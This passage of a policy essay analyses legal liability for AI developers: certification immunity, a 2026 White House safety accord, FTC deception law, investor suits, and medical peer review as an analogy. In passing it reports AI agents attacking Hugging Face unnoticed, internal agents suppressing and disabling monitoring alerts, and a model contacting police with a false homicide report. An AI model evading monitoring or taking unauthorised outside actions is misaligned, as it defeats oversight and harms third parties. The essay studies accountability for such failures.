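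Standards can also become outdated while the certificate remains valid, since a developer might release several models between annual audits. A court in a negligence case can consider what was known when the developer acted, but full immunity prevents it from considering whether the certifier's standard was still adequate. Ball's answer is that competition would let developers move to certifiers with better methods, though they could also move to certifiers with cheaper ones. The 2025 versions of SB 813 were more specific. They required certifiers to say which technical changes would require a new certificate, and they allowed the attorney general to revoke a certifier's designation if technology had made its methods obsolete.

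A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would reduce all three problems. Certified developers would start with an advantage in court, but a victim could still win by showing that the certifier had been lax or its standard was out of date. Ball accepts this as a possible variant, though he expects it might lead some developers not to seek certification. The valuation supports this concern, because a presumption that halved the chance of liability from 80% to 40% would be worth $40 million a year, less than the $50 million cost of compliance. A presumption as easy to rebut as the one in SB 813 would be worth even less.

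Ball also suggests combining the two forms of protection. Developers could have full immunity for harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, and only a presumption or no protection above it. SB 3444 did the reverse, leaving developers liable for smaller harms and protecting them from claims over the largest. Under Ball's threshold, a developer might still seek certification to avoid frequent claims over ordinary misuse. Victims could still sue it over the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

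## The White House accord and the law of false promises

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies and President Trump signed a one-page safety pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's new official term for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord gives the companies no immunity and sets no penalties. Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal, but a company that makes false statements about its safety practices may be liable to consumer protection agencies or its investors, even if no law required it to make those statements.

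### The terms of the accord

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company undertakes to have four layers of protection:

- robust internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways";
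- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking is the most demanding, because an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be strong evidence that a company's controls had failed. The other terms let the companies decide how much to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The published terms also do not specify which records an auditor may see or require a company to publish the findings. A company could show an evaluator a few documents for a week and claim to have complied.

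The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could give "robust" a more definite meaning. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The companies' lawyers may therefore prefer general standards to a specific agreement, such as one to test every model for at least ten weeks before release.

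The accord still improves on the commitments that the Biden White House secured in 2023, which had no monitoring mechanism. An auditor who reports to independent directors could find problems that managers would rather ignore.

### What happens if a company breaks it

The accord contains no penalty. It is probably not a contract, because a contract requires an exchange and the government promised the companies nothing in return. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the terms into law as the technology develops, but did not ask for immediate legislation.

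Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Emil Michael. At first, nothing the government released gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had a working group on the accord, run by Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Michael was to build a system for reporting incidents.

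The task force told companies it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It called incident reporting a national security duty but did not specify how it would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Clayton said the public wanted government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Its 120 days end in February 2027.

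On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

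The dates make compliance with the accord easier to check. In September, signatories had no deadline for hiring an auditor. From January 2027, any signatory without an auditor will have missed the deadline. The White House announced no consequence for missing a date, but the FTC may be able to act if a company falsely claims to have met one.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect consumers' decisions about a product.

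The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was injured. It could therefore act against a developer that falsely claimed to have run a test, whereas a negligence claimant could sue only after an accident. But section 5 gives consumers no private right of action, so only the FTC can enforce it.

A specific claim is easy to test against this standard. For example, a developer might tell business customers that its staff monitor every test of a hacking-capable model around the clock, when nobody watches at weekends. The claim is false, and a reasonable customer would believe it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, though the developer could try to show that its customers did not care how it ran its research. A bank that had connected the developer's agents to its own computers probably would care.

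A claim to have "robust internal controls" is harder to attack. The FTC does not generally pursue puffery, the vague or exaggerated praise that reasonable buyers do not take literally. But even a vague claim can imply that a company meets some minimum standard. In 2002, Microsoft settled FTC charges that it had overstated the security of Passport, its online sign-in service. The FTC knew of no breach, but alleged that Microsoft lacked reasonable measures to protect users' information. Similarly, a signatory of the accord that claimed robust controls but had nobody checking them could be liable for deception, though the risk would be much lower if its controls were merely mediocre.

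California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar issue under state law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. Yet the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also points to OpenAI's later discovery that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reports.

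"Constant oversight" is the state's paraphrase, and much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. If OpenAI claimed that people watched its tests continuously, the missed attack is strong evidence against that claim. If it claimed only to monitor tests, it can answer that the agents evaded its monitoring.

### Promises that a company later changes

A promise about the future is harder to treat as deception than a false statement about current practice. If a company sincerely promises in September to hire an auditor and changes its mind in February, the promise was not a lie. The FTC would have a better case if internal messages showed that the company never meant to hire an auditor, or if it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it.

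The FTC has sometimes held companies to old promises after they changed their policies. Gateway Learning, the company behind the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers and revised its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

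This reasoning could also help a hospital whose developer stopped screening its AI agents partway through a contract, because the hospital would have paid for a protection it no longer received. It would be of little use to the public, who usually have not given the developer money or data in return for its safety framework.

### The FTC's inquiry and its powers

The FTC made its inquiry into AI companies public on 30 September, the day after the signing. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which investigated the Hugging Face hack. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. In a deception case, the FTC can use the marketing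 material to compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. As of early November, the FTC had announced no legal action against OpenAI or Anthropic. Ferguson has said developers should answer for harm their systems cause, and that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and not acted on their own. If he is right about the logs, the companies will find it harder to present the incidents as accidents nobody could control.

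Even if the FTC proves deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of recovering money from deceptive companies in federal court. The FTC's usual remedy is an order that forbids further deception and may require new procedures. A company that breaks the order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and the total grows quickly if the FTC counts each affected customer as a separate violation.

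Facebook went through both stages. In 2012, it accepted an order over claims that it had misled users about their privacy, and paid nothing. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A new order required an independent privacy committee of the board, an outside assessor and regular certifications of compliance by Zuckerberg. In September 2026, Zuckerberg promised similar arrangements for AI safety, but no regulator can fine his company for neglecting them.

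The FTC could put the accord's terms into an order of this kind if it caught a signatory in a deception, but it is less clear that it would want to. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* notes that only two of the FTC's five seats are filled, both by Republicans, after Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025. Ferguson helps lead the task force that is working with the signatories, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. The subpoenas show that the FTC is willing to investigate, but Trump describes the accord as self-policing and may not welcome a severe order against its signatories.

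State attorneys general can sue without the president's approval. Most states have their own laws against deceptive practices, and eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but states could use the same laws against false claims about security or testing. California could also sue under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

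### What investors can sue over

Investors misled by a company's safety claims can sue it under federal Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something material, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. The rule covers private share sales as well as those on a stock exchange.

Courts often reject such claims when they concern a code of conduct. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had violated the company's ethics code, which he had publicly promoted. The shares fell and investors sued. In 2017, a federal appeals court in California ruled against them because such codes are "inherently aspirational". If courts treated such codes as guarantees, any breach by an executive could become securities fraud.

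Lawsuits over statements of measurable fact fare better. Massey Energy told investors that its coal mines had lower injury rates than the industry average. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in April 2010, investors sued, alleging that the published rates were false. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later agreed to pay $265 million to settle it.

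A safety framework contains both kinds of statement. If Anthropic says it is committed to responsible development, an investor who sues over the statement will probably lose. If it says its ASL-3 classifiers are running on a model and they are not, the statement looks more like Massey's. Its conditional pledge to delay a dangerous model falls between the two. The pledge is more precise than an ethics code, but it concerns future conduct, and Anthropic openly reserves the right to revise it.

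Anthropic's stock market listing has increased its legal exposure. On 26 October, the day the FTC's demand for testimony became known, it filed publicly to sell shares, and Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the shares were trading in November. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, a company is liable for a materially false statement in its offering documents even if it made an honest mistake. US law protects many forecasts, but not those made in an initial public offering. However, investors can recover damages under section 11 only if the shares fall below the offering price.

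In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company may be liable even for a sincere opinion in an offering document if the document omits facts showing that the opinion had a weaker basis than a reasonable investor would expect. If a developer wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate but concealed that its own testers disagreed, an investor could sue without proving that the executives secretly shared the testers' view.

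According to Infobae, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Such warnings usually protect a company, unless it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk after misuse had occurred. Anthropic could not safely write only that its models "might" contact outsiders without permission, since one of them had already sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. But Anthropic had publicly disclosed that incident in October, which makes deception much harder to prove.

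Investors must also show that the false claim caused their loss. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP shareholders alleged that the company had exaggerated its safety procedures. In 2015, an appeals court refused to let those who had bought before the spill sue as one class under their proposed measure of damages, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Buyers of AI shares may face the same objection, because developers openly warn that their technology could be catastrophic and investors buy anyway.

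Successful claims can be large, because a small fall in the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars costs its investors billions. But the money compensates shareholders, not the victims of an accident. Much of it comes from insurers or the company itself, and so indirectly from its current shareholders.

### Commitments to the attorneys general

OpenAI has also made safety commitments to officials who can take it to court. In October 2025, it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, not to oppose the change, since both supervise charities. California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection that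 set out the terms.

On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a release, even for a model below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI would normally hold it back. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

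These terms create a duty that OpenAI cannot quietly change. After October 2025, directors who put profit before safety would violate their duty to consider only the mission. They might do this by cutting safety testing to move up a launch and beat a competitor, as the Raine family alleges Altman did with GPT-4o in 2024. An attorney general could then ask a court to order the directors to comply. Jennings and Bonta could not complain merely because the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released, because the committee has the power to stop a release but no fixed test obliges it to do so.

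The main difficulty is finding out what happened, because directors seldom record that they ignored safety for money. Bonta says his subpoenas have yielded little. His November lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but the complaint's title page does not cite charity law. He can support the claims he chose with what OpenAI told the public and the danger it created, without proving what its directors were thinking.

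The commitments also came from an unusual bargain. OpenAI wanted something that the attorneys general could oppose, so the attorneys general could ask for safety terms in return. State officials have no similar leverage over Google and Meta, which are ordinary companies with no charitable mission to protect.

### Fewer promises, or vaguer ones

A company can avoid liability for false promises by keeping its promises or by making none that a court could enforce. Silence is especially safe with investors, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that failing to disclose something violates Rule 10b-5 only if the omission makes another statement misleading.

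The choice depends on how much a specific promise is worth. Suppose a developer gains $30 million a year in contracts by making a specific safety promise, but $10 million by making a vague one. If it breaks the specific promise, its expected penalty is $22 million. The table shows its yearly gain if keeping the promise costs $15 million or $25 million.

| Developer's choice | Promise costs $15 million to keep | Promise costs $25 million to keep |
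|---|---|---|
| Make a specific promise and keep it | $15 million | $5 million |
| Make a specific promise and break it | $8 million | $8 million |
| Make only a vague promise | $10 million | $10 million |

Without the penalty, the developer would make the specific promise and break it in both cases, gaining $30 million. With the penalty, it keeps the cheaper promise. It replaces the more expensive one with vague language, and would do the same under a larger penalty. A specific promise is worth $20 million more to the developer than a vague one, so it will keep a specific promise only if doing so costs less than that. Many of the most important safeguards, such as delaying a leading model, cost far more.

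Nike's response to a lawsuit in California supports this concern. The activist Marc Kasky sued the company over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled that state law on false advertising could apply to such claims, even in press releases and letters to newspapers. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million and said it would not publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. But it published a detailed report again in 2005, with the names of its suppliers' factories.

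A 2009 study by the accounting researchers Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies disclosed less after investors sued them over their disclosures. The study mostly covered financial information such as earnings forecasts, so the finding may not fully apply to safety claims. For example, a developer that wants to sell to banks and hospitals may have to describe its safeguards even if its lawyers advise against it.

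AI developers have so far reacted in both ways. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a thinner document to satisfy SB 53 than the framework they had published voluntarily. But the accord's signatories accepted commitments with specific dates in December, after the FTC had sent its subpoenas and California had sued. They promised to hire auditors despite the threat of liability, perhaps because an auditor costs much less than a delayed release.

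Legislators can require every developer to publish specific facts, such as its auditor's name, the tests it ran and the date it last checked its sandboxes. A developer could then no longer avoid liability for false statements by being vague or saying nothing. Nike could choose to say nothing because no law required it to publish its report.

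## Doctors: hospital peer review and medical boards

The pressure on AI developers described so far comes mostly from outsiders, such as attorneys general, the FTC, investors and injured users. Doctors in the United States also answer to colleagues at their hospitals, who review their work. In 1986 Congress gave these reviewers legal immunity to encourage them to review properly. Their record is evidence on whether immunity makes a profession police itself.

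### Three layers of oversight

A surgeon needs a hospital's permission, known as clinical privileges, to operate there. In peer review, a committee of the hospital's doctors examines a colleague's work and can recommend restricting, suspending or ending those privileges. A surgeon who loses privileges at one hospital can still apply to another.

The state medical board controls the licence a doctor needs to practise in the state. Boards are public bodies, but doctors often hold most of the seats. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Oregon Medical Board has 14 members appointed by the governor: nine doctors, two physician assistants and three representatives of patients.

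An injured patient can also sue the doctor for malpractice (professional negligence) without waiting for the hospital or the board to act. An insurer usually pays the compensation, and the doctor can carry on practising.

### A complaint in Astoria, Oregon

In 1979, a doctor in Astoria complained that the surgeon Timothy Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. A committee at the town's only hospital referred the complaint to the state medical board, along with information about Patrick's other cases. The board sent him a letter of reprimand but withdrew it after he asked a court to review the proceedings. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted these events in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

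Two years later, the hospital committee reviewed Patrick's privileges and recommended ending them because his care fell below the hospital's standards. He demanded a hearing, but resigned before the five-member panel reached a decision.

The process looks less orderly given that Patrick's competitors led both reviews. Most of the hospital's medical staff belonged to the Astoria Clinic. Patrick had turned down a partnership there to set up a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then sent patients to surgeons up to 50 miles away and often refused to cover for Patrick, while criticising him for inadequate cover. One clinic partner made the 1979 complaint and later chaired the hospital hearing. Another chaired the board's investigation and drafted the reprimand. Members of the hearing panel refused to testify about their possible bias.

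Patrick sued the partners under antitrust law. A jury found that they had intended to injure or destroy competition and awarded $650,000, which the judge had to triple. A federal appeals court threw out the award in 1986. It called the doctors' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional" but held that Oregon's supervision of peer review shielded them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because no state official had the power to overturn a hospital's decision about privileges. Its ruling restored an award of $2.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peer Review Teams That Censure Doctors Can Be Sued for Damages*.

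The patient the associate left alone could have sued for malpractice if the lapse had caused an injury, but the Supreme Court's opinion mentions no such claim. The complaint went through the hospital and the board and ended in a lawsuit between doctors.

### The bargain of 1986

Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in November 1986, after the jury's verdict but 18 months before the Supreme Court restored the award. The act was not retroactive, so it could not help the Astoria doctors. The United States Code's *Encouraging Good Faith Professional Review Activities* (2011) reproduces the act's text, in which Congress found that the threat of damages unreasonably discouraged doctors from taking part in peer review. Congress also wanted to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state without anyone there discovering their record.

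The act protects reviewers from damages if they disciplined a doctor:

1. in the reasonable belief that they were furthering quality health care;
2. after a reasonable effort to obtain the facts;
3. after adequate notice and a hearing, or another procedure that was fair in the circumstances;
4. in the reasonable belief that the facts warranted the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met these conditions, and the disciplined doctor has to prove otherwise. A hospital can be confident of meeting the third condition if it follows a procedure set out in the act. The doctor gets at least 30 days to request a hearing and may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Nobody on the panel may be in direct economic competition with the doctor. If patients are in imminent danger, the hospital can suspend the doctor first and hold the hearing later.

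The Astoria panel would not have satisfied that procedure, because a competitor chaired it. The reviewers could still have had immunity, because the act also accepts other fair procedures. In *Austin v. McNamara* (1992), the appeals court that had criticised the Astoria doctors held that "reasonable belief" is an objective test. Reviewers who dislike or compete with a doctor can therefore keep their immunity if the facts justified what they did.

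The immunity covers only damages, so a doctor can still ask a court for reinstatement. It does not cover civil rights claims or suits by the federal government and state attorneys general. The act also protects people who give information to the reviewers, unless they knew it was false. It does not change patients' rights to sue the doctor or the hospital. The act shields those who judge a colleague, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded the developer whose model contributed to the harm.

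In return, a hospital must report any action over a doctor's competence or conduct that restricts privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation or to avoid one, so a resignation like Patrick's would now have to be reported. The reports go to the state board and the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that opened in September 1990. Medical boards also report their own sanctions to the data bank, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards. The public cannot look up individual doctors in it.

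An insurer that fails to report a malpractice payment faces a fine of up to $10,000. A hospital that fails to report a suspension faces no federal fine, but it can lose its immunity for three years. Before that happens, the government must investigate, give the hospital a chance to correct the problem, offer a hearing and find a substantial failure to report.

### What hospitals reported

Before the data bank opened, the federal government expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. Hospitals filed about 650 a year on average. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009), a report by Levine and Wolfe for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported a doctor by the end of 2007. By November 2008, the government had not withdrawn immunity from any hospital.

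Loss of immunity is a large sanction, but it deters little because nobody imposes it. In the deterrence inequality, G < d × c × S, S is large, but c, the chance of a sanction after detection, had been zero for 18 years.

The American Hospital Association replied that the number of reports does not measure danger to patients, according to Good Morning America. This is partly right, because a small hospital can go years without a serious case. In rural Kansas, 69% of hospitals had never filed a report, compared with 25% in Connecticut. The early forecasts were also guesses. But if hospitals had filed the 5,000 reports a year that the government expected, the average hospital would have filed about 15 by the end of 2007. Differences in size alone are unlikely to explain why almost half had filed none.

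Some hospitals admitted to avoiding reports. Levine and Wolfe describe a federally funded study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, in which 20% said they had made more use of measures they did not have to report. The most common were closer monitoring (13%) and requiring further training instead of restricting privileges (12%). Only 5%, or about seven hospitals, had increased their use of suspensions shorter than 31 days. Monitoring and training may protect patients well, but a short suspension for a doctor who deserves a long one is harder to defend, because it will not appear in the data bank when the next hospital checks.

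Penalties do seem to increase reporting. Another study found that hospitals in states with strong penalties for not reporting were 40% more likely to have reported a doctor over five years than hospitals in states with no penalties, or about 11 extra reports per 100 typical hospitals. The researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals, but states with strong penalties may also be stricter in other ways. The highest state fine was only $10,000, far less than a hospital could lose if a disciplined doctor won a large lawsuit.

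A hospital may also have nothing to report because it never investigates. At Redding Medical Center in California, two heart doctors performed unnecessary procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002, according to a 2008 study of evidence from an FBI raid. The doctors brought in a lot of money, and one of them used his influence to block peer review. State inspectors noticed in 1999 that the hospital was not properly reviewing heart surgery. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, found the same problem but renewed Redding's accreditation for three years. The FBI acted after a whistleblower complained. The hospital's owners later paid about $54 million to settle the federal case and set up a $395 million fund for 769 patients and their families.

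The reviewers in Astoria had a financial reason to punish a competitor, and the hospital in Redding had one to protect its top earners. Immunity makes it safer to discipline a colleague but doesn't remove either motive.

Nobody kept a national count of suspensions before 1990, so the 1986 act's effect on their number cannot be measured. Fear of lawsuits does not convincingly explain the low numbers, however, because a federal survey of court cases in 1996 found that the act's immunity had protected peer review in the vast majority of them.

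### What medical boards do with the reports

A hospital's report is usually better evidence than an ordinary complaint, because other doctors have already investigated. An official in New York said 31% of the reports her office received from health facilities led to misconduct charges or the surrender of a licence. In many states, fewer than 10% of consumer complaints led to disciplinary action.

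Even so, boards often took no action against doctors whom hospitals had sanctioned. Of the 9,877 doctors whom hospitals had reported, Levine and Wolfe counted 5,359 with a hospital sanction that no board action followed. (Their other totals imply a higher number, about 6,300.) A board might reasonably decide that a hospital's restriction was enough for a first incident, but 952 of these doctors had at least two hospital reports, and one had nine.

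*Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024), also for Public Citizen, is the most recent national comparison. It counts actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking, suspending or restricting a licence. Boards took 0.81 such actions per 1,000 licensed doctors a year in 2021 to 2023, down from 0.92 in 2019 to 2021.

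About half of that decline came from a rise in the number of licences. The figures imply roughly 1.5 million licences, which is more than the number of doctors in the country because many doctors are licensed in several states. A doctor who adds a licence to treat patients by video lowers the national rate even if boards are as strict as before. The number of actions also fell, from 1,493 in 2019 to 1,196 in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook could not determine how much the pandemic contributed.

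The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* gave a national rate of 3.05 per 1,000 for 2009, but that count included probation. Oshel and Steinbrook leave probation out because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable, so comparing their figures with the 2009 rate makes the fall look much steeper than it was.

Medical boards receive many complaints for each serious sanction they impose. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* records 9,707 complaints, and the board took 94 serious actions in 2023. The ratio of about 100 to 1 is only a rough guide, because the years differ and many complaints may have nothing to do with dangerous care. According to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report*, that board opened a record 3,938 cases in 2025, and the number of investigations it starts each year has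 risen by more than 70% since 2020. Its serious actions fell from 29 in 2020 to 24 in 2023.

### Whether doctors report colleagues

Hospitals and boards can act only on problems they hear about, and colleagues are often the first to notice. In *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*, DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) asked doctors what they did when a colleague was impaired or incompetent. They mailed a questionnaire and $20 to a random sample of 500 US doctors from each of seven specialties. Of the 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 (64.4%) replied.

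Only 64% of the doctors surveyed completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 17% had known of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and 67% of those doctors had reported the most recent one to a hospital, professional society or other authority.

The true reporting rate is probably lower, because some people will not admit that they kept quiet. The researchers also could not check whether the colleagues really were impaired or incompetent, and some cases may have been honest disagreements about treatment. Several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind, so the 17% is not the share of doctors who are dangerous.

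When several doctors know about a problem, each may leave it to the others, so that no one reports it. The most common reason for silence, which 19% of the doctors with such knowledge gave, was that they thought someone else was dealing with the problem. A reporting rate of 67% therefore gives less assurance than it would if doctors decided independently. In that case, if three colleagues each had a 67% chance of reporting a surgeon, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 96%.

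Another 15% had kept quiet because they believed nothing would happen. This links two terms of the deterrence inequality. When a hospital rarely sanctions doctors (a low c), their colleagues report fewer problems, so detection (d) falls too.

Fear of retribution kept 12% from reporting. Doctors who worked alone or with one partner reported 44% of the time, compared with 76% for those in hospitals. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedures, or may depend on other doctors for referrals and fear losing them. The clinic's treatment of Patrick shows that losing referrals is a realistic threat. The 1986 act protects honest informants from damages, but it does not require colleagues to keep referring patients to them.

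### What malpractice payments show

Patients have a stronger motive to complain than colleagues do, but few sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined a random sample of hospital records from New York State and estimated that negligent care caused 27,179 injuries there in one year, including 6,895 deaths. Localio and colleagues matched the records to malpractice claims in 1991 and found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries had led to a claim.

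The payments that patients do win still help identify risky doctors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) used the data bank to analyse 66,426 claims paid against 54,099 doctors from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of practising doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims (Stanford Law School, *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims*, 2016).

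Part of this concentration would arise by chance. If the claims had fallen at random on 900,000 doctors, a rough figure for the profession, the unluckiest 1% would have accounted for about 17% of them. Specialty also matters. According to The Hospitalist, neurosurgeons' risk of a further claim was about twice that of doctors in internal medicine. But compared with doctors who had one paid claim, those with two had almost twice the risk of another.

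Doctors often argue that a claim, especially a single one, reflects bad luck. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* describes this view and suggests that lawyers may also be more willing to sue a doctor known to have paid before. It cites earlier research that found a higher risk of future claims among doctors with several paid claims, even within the same specialty. A second or third claim is therefore a good reason to examine a doctor's work, but it does not prove incompetence. Under the 1986 act, a settlement creates no presumption of malpractice.

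Malpractice claims help with detection, because hospitals already have to consult the data bank and can see which doctors have repeated claims without needing a colleague to speak up. Malpractice payments work less well as a sanction, because insurance covers most of the cost and the doctor keeps the licence. Concentrating on the riskiest 1% of doctors would also leave out the other 99%, who account for 68% of paid claims.

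### The case for peer review

Usually only another surgeon can judge whether a surgeon should have operated. Courts and medical boards also rely on doctors for this judgement, and boards value hospital reports because peers have investigated the case. Replacing peer review with outside inspectors would therefore not remove the need for doctors to judge other doctors.

Confidentiality is supposed to make those judgements more honest, because a nurse may describe a surgeon's mistake more frankly to a committee than to a jury. Most states restrict the use of peer-review records in malpractice trials. But confidentiality also prevents patients from telling whether a committee was frank or lenient. Peer review hardly took place at Redding, yet confidentiality would still have protected it.

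Defenders also worry about punishing honest mistakes. Careful doctors sometimes have bad results, particularly with very sick patients, and they may refuse difficult cases or hide errors if every mistake endangers their career. In a 2025 survey, *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, 57% of respondents said they avoided complex cases because of the review process. Only 27.9% said they were always told when someone filed a report about them. The survey had only about 120 respondents, and doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so it cannot show how common unfair reviews are, though what happened to Patrick makes the complaint plausible.

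Hospitals can respond to an honest error with training or supervision, which may make patients safer than a suspension would. A 2008 review of peer review in California found that hospitals and other health organisations tried many such remedies before proposing formal discipline, and that the process almost never took less than a year. Taking that long is reasonable when a doctor needs to learn a new technique, but if the doctor is dangerous, patients are at risk in the meantime.

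An editorial published with the survey by DesRoches and colleagues made a broader defence. It accepted that reporting by colleagues is imperfect but described it as one part of a complex web of quality checks (as reported in Newswise's *Most physicians support reporting impaired incompetent colleagues but many do not*, 2010). This argument works best when the checks are independent. In Astoria, clinic partners took part in both the hospital's review and the board's. At Redding, outside inspectors found the problem but did not make the hospital fix it.

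### What low sanction rates can show

On its own, a rate of 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 doctors could mean that the profession has few dangerous members, corrects them informally, or overlooks them.

Comparisons between states are more informative. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year and Indiana's took 0.17. Most of the gap probably reflects how the boards work, since Ohio's doctors are very unlikely to be 11 times as dangerous as Indiana's. Pennsylvania's main board took 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, a fall too fast to be explained by improvement among its doctors.

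These comparisons do not show how often boards should discipline doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook calculate that boards would have taken 2,803 serious actions in 2023 if all of them had matched Ohio's rate, more than twice the actual number. They treat a higher rate as better performance but do not claim that Ohio's rate is high enough to protect patients. A strict board may also punish some doctors who needed only training.

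A better test would start with patients' records, as the Harvard study did, and check whether anyone dealt with each serious failure. The available figures allow only a crude version. The study estimated 27,179 negligent injuries in New York in one year, more than eight times the 3,154 reports that all US hospitals sent to the data bank in its first three years and four months. Most of those injuries would not have justified a long suspension, because a competent doctor can be negligent once. But the gap is too large for a hospital to treat a lack of reports as proof that its doctors are safe.

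## Lawyers and auditors: discipline by colleagues and what replaced it

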